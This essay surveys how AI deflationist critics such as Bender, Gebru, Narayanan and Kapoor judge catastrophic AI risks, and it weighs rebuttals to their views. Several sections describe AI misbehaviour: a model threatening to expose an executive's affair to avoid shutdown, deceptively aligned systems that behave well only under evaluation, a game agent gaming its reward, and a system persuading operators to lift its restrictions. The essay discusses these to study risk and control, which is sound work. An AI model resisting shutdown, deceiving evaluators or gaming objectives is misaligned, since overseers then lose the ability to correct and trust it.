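# Which catastrophic AI risks are accepted by critics who deny that AI has a mind or goals

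## What AI deflationists deny, and what counts as a catastrophe

Deflationism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that AI systems lack minds, understanding or goals, or that people should treat them as tools. Its best-known defenders include Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and writer. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's systems, accepts a small part of it. All of them have played down the fear that AI will seize control from humanity. They agree much less on what other harms AI could cause and how severe those harms could be.

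Something without a mind can still be dangerous, and Bender gave an example on the podcast she hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In the episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they were mocking the argument that smarter beings end up caging less smart ones, as humans cage zoo animals. Bender pointed out that plenty of viruses and bacteria "can take us out". A virus doesn't understand or want anything, so a critic who thinks AI has no mind may still think it could kill a great many people. The only way to find out is to look at what the critic says about particular dangers.

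### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers first train it on something close to all the text on the internet to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After that stage alone, it just continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further, for instance with feedback from people or other models, until it answers questions and follows instructions. Critics often describe language models as only next-word predictors. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that this description fits the product of one stage of training, and that today's models are very different.

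An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or sending a message. The program returns the result as text, the model writes the next command, and this repeats until the task ends. Calling such a system an "agent" doesn't imply that it has a mind.

Critics do not dispute that language models can act through other software. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) describes multi-step actions across apps and models, and grants that developers have eased some of the old reliability problems by having agents verify one another's results. Bender, more dismissively, describes a machine for extruding synthetic text, which people have wired into other programs so that it sets off "random actions". "Random" is doubtful, because agents do finish working pieces of software, which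 they could never do by acting at random.

### Three denials

Someone who calls AI "just a tool" may be denying that AI understands or experiences anything, that it has goals of its own, or that superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) is near or even makes sense as an idea.

Bender and Hanna wrote in a 2023 article for Scientific American that language models "have no understanding of what the text means". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, published by Tech Policy Press, Bender and Nanna Inie object to describing AI with words like "think" and "recognize". They object even to "ignore", because only something that could pay attention can ignore. Understanding is separable from conscious experience, and a person could attribute beliefs to a model while denying that it is conscious. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling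 and colleagues (2025) distinguish conscious experience from states such as knowledge, belief and desire. They think one can sometimes attribute those states to a language model without assuming much about its inner nature, but they urge more caution about attributing conscious experience.

Critics who deny that AI has goals are partly making a claim about responsibility. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing a system by what people build it or use it to do, and assigning agency to those people. Described that way, a chatbot is a tool that a company uses to pursue its goals, and has none of its own.

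The denial about superintelligence contains two different claims. The first is a forecast, such as "not for fifty years", which can be revised when a stronger model comes out. The second is that the idea is confused, so there is nothing to forecast. Bender makes both. She said on the podcast that artificial superintelligence is "never gonna happen". She and Hanna make the second claim in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an extract from their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that general intelligence has no accepted definition, and that talk of superintelligence assumes people and machines can be ranked by a single measurable quantity, an assumption they trace to race science.

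Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence incoherent "as usually conceptualized", but their objection has little to do with how capable AI becomes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet, accepts that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, the ability to modify one's environment, which humans have always gained by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. They argue that capability becomes dangerous only if it turns into power, which they think people can prevent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) extends the claim to AI that improves itself, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system. Evidence that organizations hand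 over control carelessly would therefore count against their view much more than a record test score would.

The main figures, then, deny different things:

- Bender makes all three denials.
- Narayanan and Kapoor chiefly deny that superintelligence is a coherent idea, though they also think it inaccurate to view current AI as a humanlike intelligence.
- Marcus denies understanding and goals to present systems only, and has hopes for what AI might become.
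- LeCun denies only that language models lead to human-level AI, which he thinks other breakthroughs might achieve.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, sorts the critics into about eight "wings" in his 2024 essay *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, a useful guide to Marcus's hopes and LeCun's position. Marcus fits several wings and has his own entry. LeCun appears only in a footnote, as "adjacent" to the wing of cognitive scientists who doubt that larger language models alone will reach human-level AI.

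### Does "AI" name anything?

Bender also objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an article for an Oxford reference work, she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They needed a name for several unrelated problems (programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks, "self-improvement" by machines) that would appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from the rival field of cybernetics. They presented the claim that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence only as a conjecture, and so, Bender says, never had to support it.

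The things called AI today are even more varied. Bender's list includes software that predicts protein shapes, chess and Go programs, machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems, face matching, text and image generators, and systems that purport to identify criminals from photographs. Calling them all AI makes it look as if one flexible learner did everything, when people built each system for its own purpose. Bender declines to define AI. In her view, definitions don't help because they rely either on human intelligence, which is itself ill-defined, or on a vague likeness to people. The UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes a shorter version of this view, that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

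This seems right as a warning against crediting one system with another's success, since success at protein folding doesn't show whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice. But the claim that the systems are all purpose-built now fits language models less well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the work a programmer must do to get a computer to perform a new task. They observe that language models have made it relatively trivial to build a program for translation, which Bender lists as a separate technology.

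If "AI" does not name a single thing, as Bender argues, then nobody can answer "could AI cause a catastrophe?" without knowing which system is meant, who is using it, and what it is connected to. Critics who agree with Bender on little else could accept this point.

### What the critics call themselves

These critics don't call themselves "deflationists". The label comes mostly from philosophers and psychologists who think the critics are wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues use "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mental life to language models are accurate, and "deflationism" for the denial of that view. They add that most people in the dispute argue about one capacity, such as understanding, and take no position on the rest. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use "deflationary" for the claim that language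 models are "just" next-token predictors.

Carrigan (2024) comes closest to calling himself an AI deflationist, though he tries out the stance without adopting the name. *What would it mean to take a deflationary stance towards Generative AI?* suggests starting from the description of generative AI as just "software", into which people have put an enormous amount of capital and excitement. He borrows the term "deflationary" from a style of philosophy he associates with Richard Rorty, and he wants to deflate the debate about generative AI as much as the technology itself.

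Otherwise the names vary. Riley calls himself an "AI Skeptic". According to KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, Bender and Hanna proudly use the title "AI hype busters". Narayanan and Kapoor write of "normalist thinking". Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans prefer to name the technology rather than themselves. As Farrell explains in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, they see language models as cultural and social technologies, not "intelligent, autonomous agents". Opponents use harsher names. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk criticizes people who repeat that AI is a "stochastic parrot", the phrase Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors used for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

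*The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode of the journalistic podcast The Last Invention, also sorts the critics into three camps: those who think the industry is a con, those who think language models are the wrong path to human-level AI, and those who think AI is a normal technology that institutions will adopt slowly. These categories explain fairly well why people doubt the industry, but they are a poor guide to what those people fear, because both a con and a normal technology can do a great deal of damage.

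### Two senses of "goal"

Much of the argument about control depends on the word "goal", which has two meanings. Having a goal can mean wanting something, with whatever feeling wanting involves. It can also mean continuing to steer towards an outcome when obstacles appear. A chess program has a goal only in the second sense. If its opponent blocks its attack, it searches for another route to checkmate, but it would be odd to say that it wants to win.

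The outcome also doesn't have to be what the designers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program trained to race a boat in a video game. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets and collecting points, and never reached the finish line.

The best-known argument that AI would resist its operators relies only on the steering sense. The physicist Max Tegmark credited it to Steve Omohundro during the panel that Bender and Hanna were reviewing. Suppose a system selects its actions by whether they bring some outcome closer. Being switched off would make almost any outcome harder for it to reach, so a sufficiently capable system will tend to select actions that keep it running. Tegmark used the word "want", but the argument works as well without it.

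He then offered an experiment as evidence. By his account, an AI learned that it would be shut down at five o'clock, found in the company's email that the chief executive was having an affair, and wrote a message threatening to reveal it. Bender replied that the AI company Anthropic had been doing interactive fiction with its model Claude, and that the output was a sequence of tokens roughly matching this story.

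That objection is a good answer to the idea that Claude dreaded being turned off, and it raises a fair doubt about how much a staged scenario can prove. But it leaves the steering question open, because if an agent with a working email account produced the same tokens, the chief executive would receive the threat. Narayanan and Kapoor do address steering. They argue that agents built to maximize one objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real situations. This is a claim about performance, so experience can confirm or refute it.

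### How large a harm, and from what cause

Harms differ in scale. *Systemic* harm is broad social damage, such as inequality or democratic decline, that builds up across many systems and users. A *catastrophe* means mass death, or the breakdown of services a society depends on, short of human extinction. An *existential* catastrophe means extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

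They also differ in cause. An accident happens when something fails, and misuse happens when a person sets out to do harm. In misalignment, the system acts against what its developer or user intended, though nobody set out to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say this typically happens because the design or the command failed to capture the intention. Social structure covers harm that arises when people and firms use working systems to pursue their ordinary interests.

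| Cause | Systemic | Catastrophic | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Hospital software misses most cases of sepsis | An agent that runs almost every consumer device malfunctions and destroys data worldwide | One dominant company's system fails, and civilization never recovers |
| Misuse | Fraudsters send personalized phishing emails by the million | Terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon | Someone uses AI to design a pathogen that leaves no survivors |
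| Misalignment | Chatbots give toxic answers that nobody intended | An agent escapes its operators, copies itself and disables power grids | An AI told to make paperclips takes every resource on Earth to do it |
| Social structure | Owners keep the gains from automation, and inequality grows | Firms competing on cost strip the staff from essential services until the services fail | Many smaller threats add up to a collapse that nobody can reverse |

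Some of these failures have happened. For example, the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. Others, like the paperclip-making AI, are thought experiments.

The columns overlap. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, an overt AI takeover, from "accumulative" risk, in which separate threats and weakening institutions add up over time, so that harm in the left-hand column can lead to harm in the right-hand one. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this distinction in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt that social harms will add up to an existential catastrophe, but they consider those harms much more important than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. A critic can therefore leave most of the right-hand column empty and still be very worried about AI.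 The report has to establish which of the twelve cells each group of critics fills and why it leaves the others blank.

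## AI as normal technology: Narayanan and Kapoor on risk

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment could all be catastrophic or existential. But they think firms, regulators and engineers can keep these dangers well short of catastrophe, mostly with existing methods. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome, without giving it a probability. It is also partly a recommendation, since they call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Some of its reassurance therefore depends on people following that advice.

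### Why they expect people to stay in control

In the usual story about losing control of AI, systems become so capable that they gain power over the world, and then they use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop such systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means getting a powerful system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws can't black out a city if it can't access the power grid.

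Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives people time to prepare. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes the invention of a method, innovation that turns it into products, adoption by particular people and firms, and diffusion, in which workplaces and laws change to suit it. They argue that benefits and harms come mostly from use, and that widespread use takes decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity, because factory owners still had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

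Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as setting insurance premiums or assessing criminal risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Learning from the real world also takes longer than learning from a simulation. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand road trials.

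Slow adoption gives regulators time to respond to failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that grow with ordinary use. Hospitals might take twenty years to adopt a model that a hacker can use on the day it comes out, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument about misuse.

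Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a human must approve every action of the AI systems people do adopt. They argue that either the human would approve actions without really checking them, or the business would lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods from engineering and computer security. Operators can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and give it access only to what its task requires (a principle called "least privilege"). They can also make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when it crosses a set limit. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

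Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also depends on their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, because a system that could persuade its operators to lift its restrictions would not have to break them. Finally, they expect companies to want control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense.

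### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will cause accidents. They trace the failure of Epic's sepsis tool to an error that its developers missed in testing. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting something doctors already knew. They hold developers and deployers responsible for preventing such failures. They think market forces will provide enough incentive in many cases, and they want regulation to cover the rest.

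Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for a company so dominant that its going out of business would come too late to prevent the harm. Such a company, they write, "might take down civilization with it". Their example is a malfunctioning agent that runs almost every consumer device. They consider the concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and recommend decentralization. Their concession is still striking because it allows for a civilization-scale disaster in which the system has no goals and nobody intends harm. The exception may also be wider than they suggest, because a single fault in a model could affect thousands of separate firms that build their products on it.

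Narayanan and Kapoor define an arms race as a competition in which firms or governments deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, because more careful competitors would lose. They accept that this might happen in particular industries, as it did with steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Companies in those industries neglected safety because other people bore the cost, and the race ended once regulation made the companies pay. Self-driving cars are the main evidence that AI can follow the same course. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety.

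Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently from transport. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and neither the market nor regulators did much about the harms that people attribute to those algorithms. It is usually clear whose car crashed, but researchers still disagree about what social media feeds have done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their historical evidence is therefore encouraging mainly for uses of AI whose harms are easy to trace.

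Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason to expect a race between countries, because a country that regulates AI badly will mostly hurt its own people. They compare this to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race and whose local dangers provoked a backlash in many countries. Nuclear weapons did set off a race, but their Knight First Amendment Institute essay excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics that need deeper analysis. This is a large omission, because their account of civilian AI relies heavily on customers, lawsuits and licensing, which have much less influence over an army that believes its enemy is moving faster.

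### Misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about dangers such as terrorism and cyberwarfare than about an out-of-control superintelligence. They focus on where to put defenses and don't estimate how many people an attack could kill.

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can deter casual wrongdoers but will never reliably stop determined ones, because whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to collect public information about a company's employees and then to write them personalized emails. Neither task is malicious in itself. The model lacks the information to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one, since only the attacker's code shows how the tasks are connected.

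Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses "downstream" of the model, at the points where an attack has to succeed. These include email filters, browser protections and staff training against phishing. They would rely on procurement controls and screening for dangerous genetic sequences to defend against biological weapons. AI can improve such defenses. Google, for example, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which look for bugs by feeding a program unusual inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and firms can obtain powerful AI, partly because defenders need these tools too.

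Phishing is an easier case, though, because an email filter can miss a few fraudulent messages and still succeed. A system that screens orders for genetic sequences could stop nearly every dangerous order and still let through one that starts a pandemic.

### Misalignment as a "speculative" risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that further evidence could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers estimated in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless somebody intervened, the asteroid was going to either hit or miss, so the true chance was 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected only the astronomers' incomplete measurements, and further measurements settled the question.

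Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could find out. The asteroid was a speculative risk in this sense, unlike nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, more observation probably won't resolve the uncertainty, because it depends on how the future unfolds.

A speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and it may deserve a lot of attention. Astronomers were right to keep tracking the asteroid YR4. If catastrophic misalignment is a similar kind of risk, it makes sense to investigate it, and Narayanan and Kapoor support research into AI designs less prone to pursuing the wrong objective.

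*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a long rebuttal published on Substack in 2026, disputes the comparison. It puts AI much closer to nuclear war, because the outcome depends on billions of deployment decisions, on people who will deliberately misuse it, and on behavior that nobody designed.

Each side seems to be right about part of the problem. Researchers might be able to find out whether a certain way of training models produces systems that behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Predicting whether a company will release a system despite a worrying test result is much more like predicting nuclear war. How much of the risk is speculative, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, therefore depends on how much their case relies on companies behaving sensibly.

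### Paperclips and deception

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as it can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give a system that took its instructions so literally the chance to do this. A system would have to perform reliably on less important decisions before an organization let it make important ones. They imagine a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

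This reply assumes that companies test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and that they withdraw it when it fails. Many companies do, especially where a failure would be expensive and public. But the reply works best against a system that can't understand what its owners meant. A system capable of taking over the world could presumably work out that stealing paperclips would get it switched off, and would avoid stealing them during the small tasks.

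In deceptive alignment, a system appears aligned while people are evaluating it but does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers already test for it, advances in AI help detect it as well as enable it, and developers can examine the inside of a model, which no model can do to them. If the deception still succeeds, the downstream defenses against human attackers also hinder the AI.

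Here more depends on companies. They have to keep testing after release and spend money on understanding how their models work internally. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the value of looking inside a model depends on how much people invest in it. Companies must also keep a system's permissions narrow even when wider ones would make it more useful. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI carry out large tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", but they predict that the danger will discourage people from handing over too much.

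The newsletter essay *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, summarizes their position as a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to an AI so general and intelligent that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. The choice is to keep humans in the loop and not skimp on other safety measures. One of them told the newsletter's writer that there are "strong business incentives against out-of-control AI" and that the market will produce many innovations in control.

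*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the leading AI companies are in a race, so they have an incentive to tolerate errors if that lets them move faster. Some people at these companies believe the safest outcome is for their own company to reach superintelligence first, which gives even the conscientious ones a reason to hurry. The paper also argues that a system that rarely makes errors can still be dangerous, because a single failure could be catastrophic.

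The point about a single failure is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. Markets are much better at punishing frequent, visible failures, such as a self-driving car's repeated accidents, than a failure that has never happened. A successfully deceptive system would look like a good product until it caused a disaster. Regulators could require precautions in advance, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to strengthen human control. But then the protection would come from regulators, and the business incentive would matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

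### Systemic harm

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the risk of systemic harm, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent because it brought rapid urbanization, harsh working conditions and inequality. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

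This harm can occur without any malfunction or lawbreaking. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their concern as "simply about the current path of capitalism", with AI amplifying existing instabilities. The commercial incentives they rely on to prevent accidents can't remedy this, because much of the harm comes from companies successfully pursuing their interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know which systemic harms will come next. In their guide, they link chatbots that flatter their users to harms including "AI psychosis", and point out that most observers expected neither this nor AI companions. But the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized by September 2025. They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm, and say their original essay should have made clearer that resilience applies to diffuse harms as well as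 catastrophes.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research and so produce better AI systems, is the possibility that could most easily undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They discuss it only briefly in their 2025 essay. When the blogger Scott Alexander objected, they pointed to the limits outside an AI system, but added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

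In July 2026 Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). It defends the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, a qualification that had earlier appeared in a footnote. Narayanan was "not losing sleep" over the prospect, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

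A sudden jump in AI progress would weaken the comparison with electricity, because the past would no longer be much of a guide to the speed of change. The case for controlling AI might still hold, since it relies on restrictions outside the AI system. But people would have to maintain those restrictions while AI systems improved faster than before.

Ezra Klein interviewed Narayanan in October for *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show whose title closely matches the essay's distinction between capability and power. According to the show's description, Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that people have a road map for dealing with it.

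In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani founded a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad range of defenses, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

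STABL also plans to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, to give society early warning. Most existing tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. Kapoor and colleagues think performance on open-ended work is falling further behind. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that AI agents had written. The team intends to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is wise because the result could be out of date within months.

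These statements keep the main argument but make it more conditional. Narayanan himself says the framework might not hold after AI automates AI research, which some people expect to happen soon.

### The objection that AI is not normal

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about slow adoption but denies that this makes AI normal. Slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and a technology that spreads slowly could still transform human life more than any before it. It also criticizes the claim that AI is never more intelligent than people using AI. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human-plus-AI team, the claim is true by definition.

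Chess is the rebuttal's main example. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer playing together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. The rebuttal's counterexamples are protein structures and mathematical proofs. Speed did not limit people in either field, yet AI now predicts protein structures far better than they can and has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

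Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered a similar criticism from Alexander. In their guide, they explain that they never meant human ability to be fixed, since people get better as their tools do. They argue that extra computation helps much less in forecasting than in chess, because a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract nearly all the available information and the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

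That reply is reasonable about forecasting, and a contest between such a team and an AI could test it. The rebuttal cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about getting people to act against their own interests. The suicides that the rebuttal links to chatbots are more relevant, but they don't show that AI is better than people at this kind of persuasion.

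Narayanan and Kapoor are most doubtful about misalignment. They discuss misuse separately, and propose to stop biological weapons through procurement and screening. The rebuttal is less fair about catastrophe when it objects that they treat every catastrophic risk as rogue AI and ignore the most concrete one, engineered pathogens. But they give biological weapons only a couple of sentences, which is very little for a danger that could kill enormous numbers of people without any rogue AI.

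### The objection that "normal" excuses AI

Audrey Watters, who writes the newsletter Second Breakfast, attacks the essay from the opposite direction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk on AI in education that she gave on November 23, she agrees that "doomers" exaggerate what AI can do and underestimate society's ability to respond, but she objects to the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, warned about AI that doesn't and can't work as advertised, and Watters asks what has changed since then. She suggests that people may have become used to the deception, not that AI has started to work as advertised.

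She also thinks the word makes AI seem like the latest stage of inevitable progress, and so hides the people directing it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America and argued that engineers serve the interests of corporations and the state while presenting themselves as neutral. She believes people have a choice about AI, whatever its promoters tell them.

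Watters is wrong to take "normal" to mean "mundane". Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected that reading in their guide, where they say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also reject technological determinism and describe their framework as a prescription as much as a prediction. Watters's worries about power overlap with their list of systemic harms, which includes the concentration of power and worsening conditions for workers.

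Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Watters more about refusing AI. They credit people who try to limit its adoption with identifying real bottlenecks and gaining valuable time. But they argue that preserving the status quo as a goal in itself hinders "technology-enabled societal progress", citing resistance to self-driving cars. Watters thinks that calling such changes "progress" takes for granted a direction that people should be free to reject.

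## Stochastic parrots: the risks Bender, Gebru and Hanna accept

Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru, like Watters, think AI companies are selling systems that don't work as advertised. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. All three accept that AI causes many kinds of harm but reject the idea that it could take over. They start from an argument about language that Bender made with the computational linguist Alexander Koller.

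### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form to something outside language, and they define it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker could use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns an actual window. A program that learns by predicting text is trained on an enormous number of expressions but never on the intents.

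In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

The octopus manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. A might well accept this. But when an angry bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks, he has nothing useful to tell her, because he has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave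 it a similar plea.

Seeing more text wouldn't have enabled the octopus to save A. People constantly find new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies.

The catapult example is more relevant to the question of harm. A accepted the octopus's reply because she assumed a person had sent it, and she supplied all of its meaning herself.

### How fluent text does harm

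Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) based a warning on this observation in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google fired Gebru for writing the paper, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026). The paper's central idea is that people reading a text automatically form a picture of whoever wrote it, including what the writer knows and wants. They do the same with a language model's output, although nobody meant anything by it. The text seems coherent because the reader supplies the coherence. Readers may then trust it as they would trust a person, even though nobody is accountable for whether it is true.

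Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Someone who can't read the original can't check the translation, and a fluent one looks reliable. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* predicts that errors will be even harder to notice in longer passages of fluent text.

Much of the paper is about prejudice in the training data. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. One widely used dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography but also pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. A model trained on such data reproduces its prejudices and may amplify them. People then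 publish the output, and developers train the next model on it.

The paper also covers deliberate misuse. The researchers Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with such text so that newcomers felt surrounded by people who agreed with them. Some recruits might then commit violence. People could also extract personal information from a model, because large models reproduce parts of their training data. Finally, the paper objects to the energy and money that large models consume. The communities least likely to benefit from the models are also the most likely to suffer from the environmental damage.

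Some of these harms could kill people, but the paper's examples involve particular people or groups. Its strongest warning, in the conclusion, is that applications designed to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". "Stochastic Parrots" doesn't specify how extreme. It refers to harm to society and to different social groups, so most of the harms it lists would count as systemic.

### Harms they describe as urgent

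In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited the stochastic parrots paper, whose listed authors replied that they wanted regulators to deal with harms that companies were already causing rather than with imagined digital minds. The harms they named were worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

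Bender's recent list is similar. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), a local news report from the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, she asked regulators to focus on harms to the environment, workers, education and health care. She described these harms as "happening right now" but didn't call any of them a catastrophe.

On Bender's account, workers can lose their jobs to AI even if it isn't any good. She told KIRO 7 about people losing work "because their boss says a machine can do their job". If the boss is wrong, the workers still lose their wages and the customers get a worse service. The show notes for *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), an episode of the radio program Techtonic, link to a study of about 25,000 workers in which AI saved users only 3% of their time. That figure is from early 2025 and may well be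 out of date. If AI can now do much more of the work, Bender's worry about jobs becomes more serious.

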